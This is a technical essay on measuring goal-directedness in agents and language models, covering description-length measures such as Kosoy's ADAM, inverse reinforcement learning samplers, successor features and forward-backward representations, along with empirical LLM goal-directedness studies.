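The size of the circuit stands for its running time. The coefficients a, b, c and d are weights relative to one bit of program, and some may be zero. With c = 1 and the others at zero, C counts length and time as Kt does.

The description length includes the logarithm of running time, but memory enters without a logarithm. In the grid with ten objects, value iteration stores about 4 × 10¹⁷ values, so even a tiny weight on memory would make the description extremely long. A planner can avoid storing these values by exploring one sequence of moves at a time and recomputing values when it needs them. With four actions and two outcomes per action, a plan of 36 steps then takes about 8³⁶, or 2¹⁰⁸, steps of computation, which adds 108 bits if the logarithm of running time has a weight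 of one.

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some utility function U and prior ζ satisfy the following condition for every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π:

> C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g

The reference prior ζ₀ gives each environment a weight of 2^−C, so it favours environments that are simple to compute. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from that prior, and it becomes very large if the agent is certain of something the prior leaves open. Explaining odd behaviour by supposing that the agent thinks every other action leads to disaster therefore increases D.

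The condition concerns the simplest policy that does as well as π, which may be far simpler than π itself. Suppose it takes 200 bits to describe U and 50 to describe the departure from the reference prior. If every policy that does as well as π takes at least 1,000 bits, g is at least 750. If a 300-bit rule of thumb does just as well, this choice of U and ζ supports a g of only 50. Clumsy agents score low because simple policies can match them. In the gridworld, by contrast, the compression gain was larger for the clumsy route than for the perfect one.

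In this measure, C(U) includes the computation needed to evaluate the utility function but not the computation needed to optimise it. For the policies π′, the measure counts whatever planning they do. A high score therefore means that doing well at the goal takes much more work than stating it. The logarithmic exchange rate still limits the score, because one competing policy plans for U directly, and the measure counts only its code, its memory and the logarithm of its running time.

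The contrived reward that pays an agent for following its own policy seems to threaten this measure too. C(π) exceeds that reward's C(U) by at most a small constant, which suggests that C(π) can never be much larger than C(U). Kosoy replied that this limit applies only to the contrived reward. Evaluating that reward means running the policy, so C(U) is about equal to C(π) and g is close to zero. Another reward may have a C(U) far below C(π), and the definition uses whichever reward gives the highest g.

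### The version without time

Kosoy later corrected her claim that the definition needs a penalty for computation. The original argument assumed that the prior is computable. Solomonoff's prior, a mixture of all computable hypotheses weighted by their simplicity, is not computable, although every hypothesis in it is. If Solomonoff's prior is the reference ζ₀, the beliefs of an agent that holds exactly that prior add nothing to the description length, and there may be no computable policy that matches the optimal one. The gap between goal and policy is then unbounded, even when only program length is counted.

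*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* develops this version into the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM):

> g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

M is a universal machine whose Solomonoff prior represents the agent's beliefs. The minimum runs over all policies that do at least as well as π under those beliefs. For a computable policy, g exceeds K(π) by at most a constant. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

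A reader of the post objected that some strong optimisers would still score low. One example is a program that approximates the ideal agent AIXI and improves as its search budget grows. The programmer can set the budget with the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but values that quickly become too large to write out. The program then pursues its goal extremely well, but its description is short, so g is small. Kosoy agreed and called the unbounded version a toy model. She expects a realistic one to use a complexity measure that includes computation. The correction resolves the mathematical objection, but it seems the score must still count running time to rate powerful planners highly.

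Kosoy also proposes looking for environments in which planning stays manageable, because resource limits imposed on arbitrary programs tend to work badly. In her language of compositional polytope-MDPs, a modeller builds an environment from parts that don't interact and processes that run on different timescales. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that the time needed to find the optimal policy is then polynomial in the length of the description. With planning that fast, the logarithm of its time would be small, and it would matter much less which description included it. She has yet to show that such a language can describe realistic environments.

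### How hard is g to compute?

Kosoy left open how much computation it takes to evaluate g, both for an observer who can only query the policy and for one who has its program. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* does not answer this. It lists a few basic properties of ADAM and says that little else is known about it.

The definition seems to make the question difficult. To show that g is at least 750 in the example above, an observer has to find a suitable goal and prior, then rule out every policy with complexity below 1,000 bits that does as well. Searching through these policies as in Levin's scheme could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. A proof might avoid the search, but it would have to show that no small circuit or fast program can do as well, and complexity theorists have few methods for proving this kind of statement. Even Kt is probably hard to compute. Deciding whether a string's Kt complexity is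 at least half its length is as hard as any problem in EXP, under reductions that may use extra information prepared for each input size.

Counting the planner's running time as part of the description therefore makes the observer's task well defined, but the task still takes too much computation. The observer must solve the same planning problems and also search for goal-free programs.

### Doubling the penalty on goals

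Orseau and colleagues propose the speed prior for devices because it penalizes a device that contains a planner for the time the planner takes to run. But they apply no such penalty to their agents' planning, which creates the opposite problem.

Under the speed prior, a device with a 100-bit program that runs for 2³⁰ steps counts as 130 bits, because the running time adds 30. The same device can be described as an agent with a reward for doing what the device does. Ignoring the few bits needed for the rewriting, that reward counts as 100 bits, since the time penalty applies only to devices. The agent description is therefore 30 bits shorter, even though it describes the same device. Orseau and colleagues point out that everything might then look like an agent. As an example of a remedy, they suggest giving a reward of length ℓ a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, which doubles the number of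 bits it counts as. The device then counts as 200 bits when described as an agent and 130 when described as a device. Their experiments used neither of these priors.

Critics have called the doubling ad hoc, and the arithmetic supports this criticism. Even with doubling, a disguised device gets a shorter description as an agent if the logarithm of its running time exceeds its program length. For example, a 40-bit program that runs for 2⁶⁰ steps takes 100 bits to describe as a device and 80 as an agent. Doubling also penalises genuine goals. If a 60-bit reward explains behaviour that otherwise takes 100 bits to describe, the agent description is 40 bits shorter before doubling and 20 bits longer after it.

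Kosoy's measure handles the disguise more precisely because it counts the utility function's own running time. Under that rule, the disguised reward in the first example comes to 130 bits, the same as the device, so it loses its advantage. The rule adds almost nothing to the total for a genuine goal that is quick to evaluate, such as "reach the blue balloon". The planner's running time is still not counted, so an agent still gets credit for solving a hard planning problem.

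### Is an approximate score an error?

However running time is counted, an observer without enough compute to calculate the exact score has to use an approximation. For example, a planner that looks ten steps ahead saves no bits on the first 26 moves of an agent that walks straight to a balloon 36 steps away. Some would say the observer has underestimated the score. Others would say the low score is correct, because the goal did not help that observer predict the agent's moves until the balloon was within ten steps.

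The view that the score is too low fits the ordinary meaning of having a goal. The agent was heading for the balloon all along, and the observer does not change that by buying a faster computer. Treating the exact score as the target also gives the observer a reason to test whether more computation changes the result. Without the exact score as a standard, it is hard to say what is wrong with a bad planner.

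Dennett justified talk of goals by its usefulness in prediction. This favours a bounded observer, because a 30-bit description that takes 10,000 years to decode cannot give a prediction in time. The unrestricted score also cannot be computed exactly. Orseau and colleagues lean towards a bounded observer, saying that the classification depends on how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. They mention a prior that would reflect the observer's computational limits but do not construct one.

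Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) provide broader support for observer-relativity in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without choosing a reference frame, which includes a boundary around the system and a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones. Without such a principle, a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. They suggest that predictive power could guide the choice of frame. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, and they do not discuss computational limits. An observer's computing budget could be one more part of the frame, but that would extend their claim.

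*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also holds that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, but it treats intractability as a defect of the framework. In its example, two mice compete for cheese while watching each other's moves. If the first mouse turns away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which requires modeling how the first reasons about the second. The computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The paper argues that failing to measure a goal under these conditions is not evidence that the goal is absent. This is hard to reconcile with treating every score an observer can compute as correct for that observer.

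The two views address different questions, so a score computed for one can mislead an observer who uses it to answer the other. A bounded score can correctly show that a goal does not help a particular observer predict the agent, but this does not imply that the agent has no goal. The bounded view also requires the observer to state the computing budget in advance and use it well. If the planner makes errors that the same budget could have removed, the score is wrong even by that observer's standard.

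A high score is more likely than a low one to hold for an observer with a faster computer. If planning time doesn't count towards the length of a description, a 30-bit goal-based description is still 30 bits long for that observer. But the faster computer may find a shorter goal-free description, which would reduce the gain. An observer who uses nearly all their computing time on planning, and little on goal-free models, will therefore tend to attribute goals too readily.

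## Can a few candidate rewards stand in for all of them?

An observer who cannot plan for every candidate reward can plan for some of them and hope that the rest would not have changed the result. The observer can use a single reward named in advance, a list written by hand, a random sample, or a search that moves from one reward towards others that fit better.

### One named goal

Most tests of goal-directedness in language models use only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities for that goal:

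> GD = (model's return − random return) / (best return at the model's level of ability − random return)

If random stacking gives a 15 cm tower, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and the model builds 17 cm, then its GD is 0.67. A model that is bad at stacking can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

The tasks use three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, which the model handles through text commands. Each height measurement has a random error of about 10%, and the model may measure a block again. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, it knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version of this second task, the environment replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.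 The last task combines all of this with unknown heights.

To estimate the best return a model could achieve at its level of ability, Everitt and colleagues test each skill separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulate 10,000 times what an agent with those error rates would achieve if it always chose the best option it could see. Finding that option takes almost no planning, because five blocks allow only ten pairs and 15 divisions into two towers.

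The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of the models. All eight are now old, so their ranking matters less than the method.

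*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's moves with an optimal plan. The model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, sees a whole grid as text and has to walk to a goal square. The grids are 7 to 15 cells on a side and range from open floor to mazes. With ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers need plans for only 300 grids, which they compute with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. The model took an optimal action 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Its accuracy was 100% on open floor and 66.6% in the densest mazes.

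Neither study searches for a reward or computes a compression gain. A fixed routine such as "measure every block ten times, then stack the two that seem tallest" would do well on Everitt and colleagues' measure, even though it mentions no goal. Accuracy is also a poor guide to code length. In a maze without circular paths, each cell has one best move. If the agent takes it 66.6% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three directions, each move takes about 1.45 bits to encode. On open floor, encoding a perfectly accurate agent's move still takes 1 bit wherever two directions tie. In these cases, the code lengths for 66.6% and 100% accuracy differ by less than half a bit per move.

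Testing one goal also leaves out any other goal that would fit better. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some grids. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. A reward that gives some value to keys might describe these moves in fewer bits than the stated goal does, but the experiment did not score such a reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. If training taught a model to keep its answers short, stopping after one measurement serves a goal that their score does not cover.

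A wrong belief can also look like a weak goal. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations, and then planned on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, but the real grid still predicted the moves better overall, at about 87% against 82.5%. When the researchers allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the reconstructed grid matched the moves better than the real one. But allowing more positions also makes a move more likely to fit by chance, and a compression score would add the bits needed to specify which position the agent was acting on.

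### A list written by hand

Each goal added to the list requires one more solve, so a list of four, as in "Agents and Devices", takes little more computation than a single goal. The difficulty is choosing which goals to list. Critics of that experiment object that the hand-picked list hides two kinds of bad explanation that a full search would turn up. One is the spurious goal, which rewards exactly the states on the agent's path. The other is the trivial goal, such as a constant reward, for which every policy is optimal.

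The trivial goal would not win an open search scored by code length, though critics expect it to win any open search because no behaviour can contradict it. A constant reward, like the reward of zero discussed earlier, predicts moves no better than blind guessing, so it would win only under a score that just checked whether the behaviour was optimal. A reward that is constant except in one bad cell does slightly better, because it rules out moves into that cell, but it still saves very little. Counting the length of the reward's own description guards against spurious goals. The practical criticism still holds, because the experiment works only when people have chosen sensible goals, and it provides no way to find them when nobody knows what the agent wants.

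Even a list of every Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, would miss some goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a 2021 theorem showing that every finite environment has some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no Markov reward can express.

For example, suppose an agent always passes two junctions and wants to turn the same way at both, whether left or right. Its return is the reward for the first turn plus the reward for the second. The returns for left-left and right-right therefore have the same sum as those for left-right and right-left, so left-left and right-right cannot both have higher returns than the other two. The observer can fix this by adding the first turn to the state, but every such addition multiplies the number of states and makes each solve slower.

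### Random rewards and a classifier

Drawing rewards at random removes the need to choose them. Xu and Rivera compare policies from three sources. They draw some uniformly at random and get others by giving every state or transition a random reward and solving for the best policy. They get the rest the same way, but with sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero in most places.

Xu and Rivera score a policy by the ratio of its probabilities under two sources. Counting how often each policy appears does not give a usable estimate of this ratio. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million deterministic policies. When Xu and Rivera solved 10,000 random rewards in unstructured environments of this size, the most common policy appeared between one and three times. Ten thousand uniform draws from a million policies would give about the same result, so the counts provide almost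 no information about the ratio.

They therefore train a classifier. Imagine flipping a fair coin and drawing a policy from a random reward if it lands heads, or uniformly if it lands tails. If the classifier's probability of heads for a given policy is p, Bayes' rule gives

> P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | uniform) = p / (1 − p)

All the planning happens while making the training examples, so scoring another policy requires no further solves. Making examples from 10,000 small environments took Xu and Rivera about 5,000 solves, because they solved half the environments and drew random policies for the rest. The most useful feature was how often a policy stays in place, which random policies do more than optimal ones. A neural network did no better than logistic regression, and neither could reliably separate sparse rewards from dense ones.

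Xu and Rivera also tried Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states in which a taxi collects a passenger and drops them off. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, for 10,000 episodes each. The classifiers separated the two groups well but did badly on new policies. The classifiers rated policies trained on the real Taxi task as products of a dense reward, even though the goal "deliver the passenger" is short to describe. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because the passenger can be delivered only once, whereas a taxi can collect most of their randomly placed rewards repeatedly. When they changed 70 to 80 actions in a policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings hardly changed.

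The researchers call these generalisation tests inconclusive. The failed loop test suggests that the classifiers were detecting a superficial pattern, such as how often the taxi stays still, rather than the pursuit of a reward.

Xu and Rivera extended the idea to Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, using an error signal from every word fragment for some copies and from only one random fragment per text for others. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of copies apart by their internal activations. The classifier correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of problems. This method detects how a model was trained, but it doesn't involve rewards or planning.

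The classifier also has trouble measuring large compression gains. The gain is the logarithm of the ratio, so to measure a gain of 25 bits, the classifier must distinguish a probability of 1 from one that is lower by one part in 33 million. Nobody can check such a figure with 10,000 examples, let alone 100. Xu and Rivera propose splitting a large ratio into a product of smaller ones, using intermediate sources of policies. That would make large ratios easier to estimate, but the classifier would still not identify the goal.

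### Why blind draws miss the goal

An observer could try to find the goal itself by drawing rewards from a simplicity prior and solving for each one. The prior gives a reward with an ℓ-bit description a probability of 2^−ℓ, so a reward with a 30-bit description turns up about once in 2³⁰ draws, or about a billion solves. After that many draws, the chance of having drawn it at least once is only 63%. Trying rewards in order of description length, shortest first, takes no more solves and never repeats one.

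Averaging over the draws does not avoid the problem. Suppose the 30-bit reward describes the behaviour in 25 bits, every other reward needs 100 bits, and the best goal-free model needs 70. The true average over rewards corresponds to about 55 bits, for a gain of 15. A sample of a million draws misses the 30-bit reward about 999 times in 1,000, and the observer then reports 100 bits and a gain of −30. The estimate of the average probability is unbiased because the rare samples that include the 30-bit reward overestimate it enough to compensate, but almost every sample gives the wrong classification.

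In practice, some wrong rewards usually predict the agent's moves better than others. If the goal is a set of six cells, a reward that marks five of them predicts many of the moves. A search can use these partly correct rewards to find the goal.

### Guided sampling

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, does this with a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each depends only on the one before. It assumes a soft-optimal agent:

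> P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the action value, the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Each step of the chain works as follows:

1. Change the current reward slightly, for example in one cell.
2. Solve the planning problem for the new reward to obtain its action values.
3. Compute the probability of the observed actions and multiply it by the prior probability of the reward.
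4. Move to the new reward if this product is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.

With a simplicity prior, the product of prior and likelihood is 2^−L, where L is the total length of the two-part code in bits. The chain therefore always accepts a proposed reward that shortens the code, and has a 2^−k chance of accepting one that lengthens it by k bits. Its search uses the same code length that determines the compression gain, although it was not designed to compute that gain.

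The second step takes a lot of computation because changing the reward in one cell can change the best action in distant cells. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) identifies this step as the main bottleneck and notes that, for control tasks with visual input, reinforcement learning can take hours or days per reward. At three hours per reward, 100,000 rewards would take 34 years.

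### Replacing actions with preferences

Brown and colleagues avoid planning by changing the data. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses pairs of recorded trajectories with a label saying which is better. The probability of a label depends only on the total reward of each trajectory:

> P(j is better than i | R) = exp(β R(j)) / (exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j)))

Working with Atari games, Brown and colleagues train a neural network to summarise each game screen as a short list of features, then freeze it and treat the reward as a weighted sum of those features. They add up the features of each trajectory only once, so testing a new set of weights takes one short multiplication per trajectory, with no planning and no access to the game. They generate 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop, or about 3 milliseconds each.

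In goal attribution, the formula cannot replace the second term of the two-part code, because it gives the code length of the labels and not of the agent's actions. The labels also have to reflect the agent's goal rather than the observer's taste. Brown and colleagues mention that labels can come from watching a learner improve, with later attempts ranked above earlier ones. An observer with an agent's training history could get labels this way, if the agent was getting better at what it now pursues. The sampled rewards would then serve as a shortlist, and the observer would still need one solve for each reward on it.

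### Sampling action values

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the actions as data and reverse the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes action values and works out the reward that would produce them:

> R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

In the earlier corridor, for example, the cell with a value of 0.81 leads to one with a value of 0.9, so the formula gives a reward of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. This is correct, since the only reward is at the goal. The calculation takes one pass instead of repeated sweeps. It also makes the direction in which the fit improves easy to compute, so the chain can take longer steps that are still likely to be accepted.

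Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with the original PolicyWalk algorithm and with a version of PolicyWalk that takes the same longer steps as ValueWalk. The table gives the seconds each algorithm needs per effective sample, meaning a sample worth as much as an independent draw.

| Algorithm | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with longer steps | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
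| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk takes nearly three days to produce 1,000 effective samples, while ValueWalk takes about 13 minutes. The researchers compared the results on the smallest grid, where the two algorithms gave matching distributions over rewards.

ValueWalk suits some priors better than others. A small random change to the action values usually implies small non-zero rewards in many places, which take many bits to describe. Random changes almost never produce a reward with a short description, such as a single goal cell. Bajgar and colleagues used a prior under which the reward in each cell varies independently, so they did not face this problem. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports using ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward, but the slower PolicyWalk in a structured environment.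 A compression score needs a prior that favours structure, so it may not be able to use ValueWalk.

For continuous environments, ValueWalk represents the action values with a neural network and computes the reward only at selected points. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. Training took between 2 and 19 hours, mostly on one graphics card. These problems have only a few state variables, far fewer than a video game screen or an environment with many movable objects.

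### Faster approximations and their errors

Chan and van der Schaar's method AVRIL, from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), takes one to five minutes on the same control problems. It replaces the chain with variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution to approximate the true one. AVRIL trains separate models of the reward distribution and the action values at the same time. Training favours action values that predict the observed actions and are consistent with the reward, and it keeps the reward close to the prior. Without the last condition, the reward could adapt to any policy the agent follows, since every set of action values implies some reward.

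AVRIL learns only a single estimate of the action values, which makes it overconfident about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues showed this on a grid of nine cells with a reward of 10 at the goal and −30 in a dangerous cell. AVRIL's distribution gave both true values extremely low probability. It also did not mark the dangerous cell as worse than most others, because the agent never went there and AVRIL does not use the environment's transition rule. A version that uses the transition rule corrected this second error.

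Overconfidence is especially harmful when predictions are used to compute a code length. When AVRIL had few demonstrations of the spacecraft landing, its average log-probability for new expert actions was about −10, or about 14 bits per action, compared with 2 bits for guessing blindly among the four actions. An observer who used these predictions directly would conclude that the goal-based description was far worse than no description, even though the agent was landing competently.

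Later work has confirmed the weakness and tried to repair it. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tried AVRIL for choosing which demonstrations to request next, found its uncertainty estimates unreliable, and went back to Markov chains with 200 to 1,000 samples per round. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the variational approach but represents uncertainty about the action values as well as the reward. It reports results competitive with Bayesian methods and leading imitation methods. It aims to learn good behaviour from demonstrations, so those results do not establish how accurate its code lengths would be.

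### What a search can certify

Once any of these methods suggests a reward, the observer can solve the planning problem for it once and count the bits needed to describe the reward and then the behaviour given that reward. If the total is 55 bits, the shortest goal-based description is at most 55 bits, even if the method that suggested the reward is unreliable. The compression gain is then at least the length of the best goal-free description minus 55, provided the observer has found the best one in the stated class. Finding it is easy for a table of reactions, but with neural networks a better goal-free model may still turn up and reduce the calculated gain.

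A failed search supports much weaker conclusions, which depend on the search method. If a million independent draws turn up no good reward, the observer can be 95% confident that all good rewards together have a prior probability below about 3 in a million. At the same confidence, this rules out any single good reward with a description shorter than about 18 bits, but not one of 30 bits. Checking a million rewards in order of description length would rule out the short ones with certainty.

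A Markov chain gives no comparable guarantee in a run of limited length. If every path from the current reward to a better one passes through rewards whose totals are 30 bits longer, the chain needs about a billion attempts to reach the better one. Researchers usually run several chains and check that they agree. Bajgar and colleagues report good agreement on their small grid, but chains would also agree if they had all missed the same reward.

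## Can one learned planner serve every candidate reward?

Guided sampling reduces the number of rewards an observer has to solve for, but each of those rewards still needs its own solve. The solves all concern the same environment, so they repeat much of the same work. An observer can instead train one planner that accepts any reward in some class as an input. The cost then becomes

> cost = training + candidate rewards × cost of one look-up + cost of scoring

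If training the planner takes as much computation as planning separately for 100 rewards, it saves computation on any list much longer than 100 rewards. The observer can also reuse the planner for other agents in the same environment. Researchers built most of these planners to let one agent switch quickly between tasks, so their experiments usually measure reward earned rather than bits saved.

### Successor features

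Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of features, R = φ · w. The features φ describe what happened in the step, such as picking up a red object, and the weights w state how much the agent wants each of those things. For a fixed policy π, the action value is then

> Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w

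where φₜ lists the features of step t. The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step. What remains, ψ, is the expected discounted amount of each feature under the policy. Barreto and colleagues call these amounts successor features. They don't depend on the reward, so an observer who has learned them once can value the policy under any new weights with one multiplication per feature.

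The value of the best policy is not linear in the reward weights. Suppose an agent at a junction can go left for coffee or right for tea, but not both. Going left is worth w_coffee, going right is worth w_tea, and the best value is the larger of the two. That value is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), so a linear function would give 2 for their sum, (1, 1), but the best value is still 1. A new reward can change which policy is best, and the old policy's successor features then describe the future under a policy the agent would no longer follow.

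Barreto and colleagues deal with this by storing several policies and combining them, which they call generalised policy improvement. For new weights, the planner values every stored policy in the current state and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If the stored values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well from every state as the best stored policy. It can do better than all of them by following one policy in one part of the environment and another elsewhere. Compared with the optimal policy for w, its loss is at most

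> 2/(1 − γ) × [ φ_max × min over j of ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε ]

Here the wⱼ are the weights for which the observer has already found the best policy, φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and ε is the largest error in the stored values.

This guarantee is weak for the goals considered so far. If every cell of a grid has its own feature, the weight vectors of two single-cell goals are √2 apart. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 28, although an agent that receives at most 1 per step can never collect more than 10. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the observer needs a solved task within 0.005 of the new goal's weight vector. With only three weights, each between −1 and 1, a regular grid that fine contains about 42 million tasks.

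The method did much better than the bound in experiments. In one, an agent crossed four rooms while collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. Successor features more than doubled the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had roughly doubled the return of learning each task from scratch. In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on four target positions also improved on eight others.

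A planner that loses little return can still make many wrong predictions. If it picks a route two steps longer than the best one, it loses only 19% of the return at γ = 0.9, but it may mispredict every move on which the routes differ. Successor features cover only rewards that are linear in the chosen features. If a door that used to open is now locked, the observer has to learn ψ again. The theory also assumes the agent sees the full state.

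### Goals as an input

A goal-conditioned value function is a network that takes a state, an action and a goal, and returns the action's value for reaching the goal. Training covers a family of goals fixed in advance, usually "reach state g" for every state g. In the 40-cell grid, one such network covers all 40 single-cell goals.

Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that a network trained to reach single goals does not extend to reaching the nearest of several goals, reaching a goal while avoiding forbidden states, or rewards spread over many states. In a deterministic grid where the episode ends at the goal, an observer can handle the nearest of two goals by taking the larger of the network's values for the two. This can fail when moves have random outcomes. Forbidden cells are a problem even without randomness, because the network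 may have learned a route that runs through them.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier aim to cover every reward. They start from the successor measure M^π, which gives the expected discounted number of future visits to each state-action pair. It amounts to successor features with one feature for every pair. To get a policy's value, they multiply the visits to each pair by that pair's reward and add up the results.

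A full table of visits is too large for most environments, so they approximate each entry by multiplying two lists of d numbers:

> M^πz(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) × ρ(s′, a′)

The forward list F summarises where the policy leads, the backward list B summarises how a pair can be reached, and ρ is the frequency of the pair in the training data. The vector z, also d numbers long, selects one policy from a family. To find the policy for a reward R, the observer averages B over the training data, weighted by reward, to get a vector z_R. The value of policy π_z under R is then F(s, a, z) · z_R.

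The training procedure defines π_z as the policy that takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. If the observer sets z to z_R, this product is the value under R of taking action a in state s and then following π_z. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own values, which makes it optimal by Bellman's theory. Training uses no rewards. It draws vectors z at random and adjusts F and B until their predictions agree from one recorded step to the next.

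A new reward then takes no planning. Suppose F is a network with a million weights. Scoring 50 moves with four possible actions each takes 200 evaluations, or about 0.2 seconds at a billion operations per second. At that speed, scoring 100,000 rewards takes under six hours, whereas running reinforcement learning separately for each would take 34 years. Scoring all 2⁴⁰ sets of goal cells would still take about 7,000 years, so the observer also needs pruning or a guided search.

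Touati and Ollivier trained these representations in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and on the video game Ms. Pacman, where the network receives four processed screens at a time. With the best representation dimension they tried, the success rate matched that of goal-conditioned methods on the arm and in the game. Using the same representations, the agent found routes around forbidden areas and to the nearer of two targets, though these tests were only qualitative.

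### Which rewards a small representation loses

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that, in finite environments, the representation can be exact only if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. For any smaller d, they show that the errors in the optimal values are arbitrarily large for some rewards. The number of state-action pairs is 160 for the 40-cell grid and over 10¹⁸ for the grid with ten movable objects, but in practice d is around 100. Touati and Ollivier had proved a bound on the loss that is proportional to the approximation error. That bound also grows with the size of the reward, so the two results are compatible.

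If a reward is uncorrelated with B, then z_R = 0 and all actions tie. The observer's code for the moves is then as long as it would be under random guessing, even if the true plan for that reward would have predicted them well.

Small representations also blur rewards that are concentrated in one place. With d = 25 in the discrete maze, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its goal. This is a problem for a compression score because single-cell goals, which are among the shortest rewards to describe, are also among the first to be blurred. Touati and Ollivier suggest training B on only the part of the state that matters. For Ms. Pacman they used the player's position, which excludes goals such as eating a particular monster wherever it is.

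Training is circular, because the policy depends on F and F has to describe the policy. Zheng and colleagues could not show that this process converges. Their one-step variant learns F and B for the fixed policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. They report 24% better performance on average over ten control domains. Using this variant as the planner in a goal score, however, changes the assumption about the agent's rationality. If the data came from random wandering, the planner rates each action as if the agent will wander randomly afterwards. It may therefore steer well away from a cliff edge that an optimal agent would walk along.

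The training data also limit what the planner can predict. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) reports that the original method had worked only on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion tasks, with data from undirected exploration. It did poorly when the data were a few near-optimal examples of specific tasks, which is often all an observer has. A modified version matched standard single-task agents trained with full access to the reward. If the data include the observed agent's own behaviour, the planner's weights may also contain information about that agent that the code length does not count.

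### Fitting a reward to a demonstration

An observer can also use the pretrained planner to infer a reward from behaviour. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) uses "behavioral foundation model" to mean an agent trained without a task to approximate the best policies for many rewards. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* that such a model learns vectors that represent tasks, and near-optimal behaviour for each task. The observer can therefore search over these vectors.

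Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, do this with forward-backward models. One of their methods adjusts z to minimise

> − Σ ln π_z(aₜ | sₜ)

This is the code length of the actions in nats, the second term inside the bracket of the compression gain. From a single demonstration on a set of simulated control tasks, the method reached about 68% of the expert's return in one minute. Ordinary behavioural cloning, which fits a network to the actions without modelling reward, reached 31% in over three hours. The best conventional method reached 70% in about seven hours. These times exclude pretraining.

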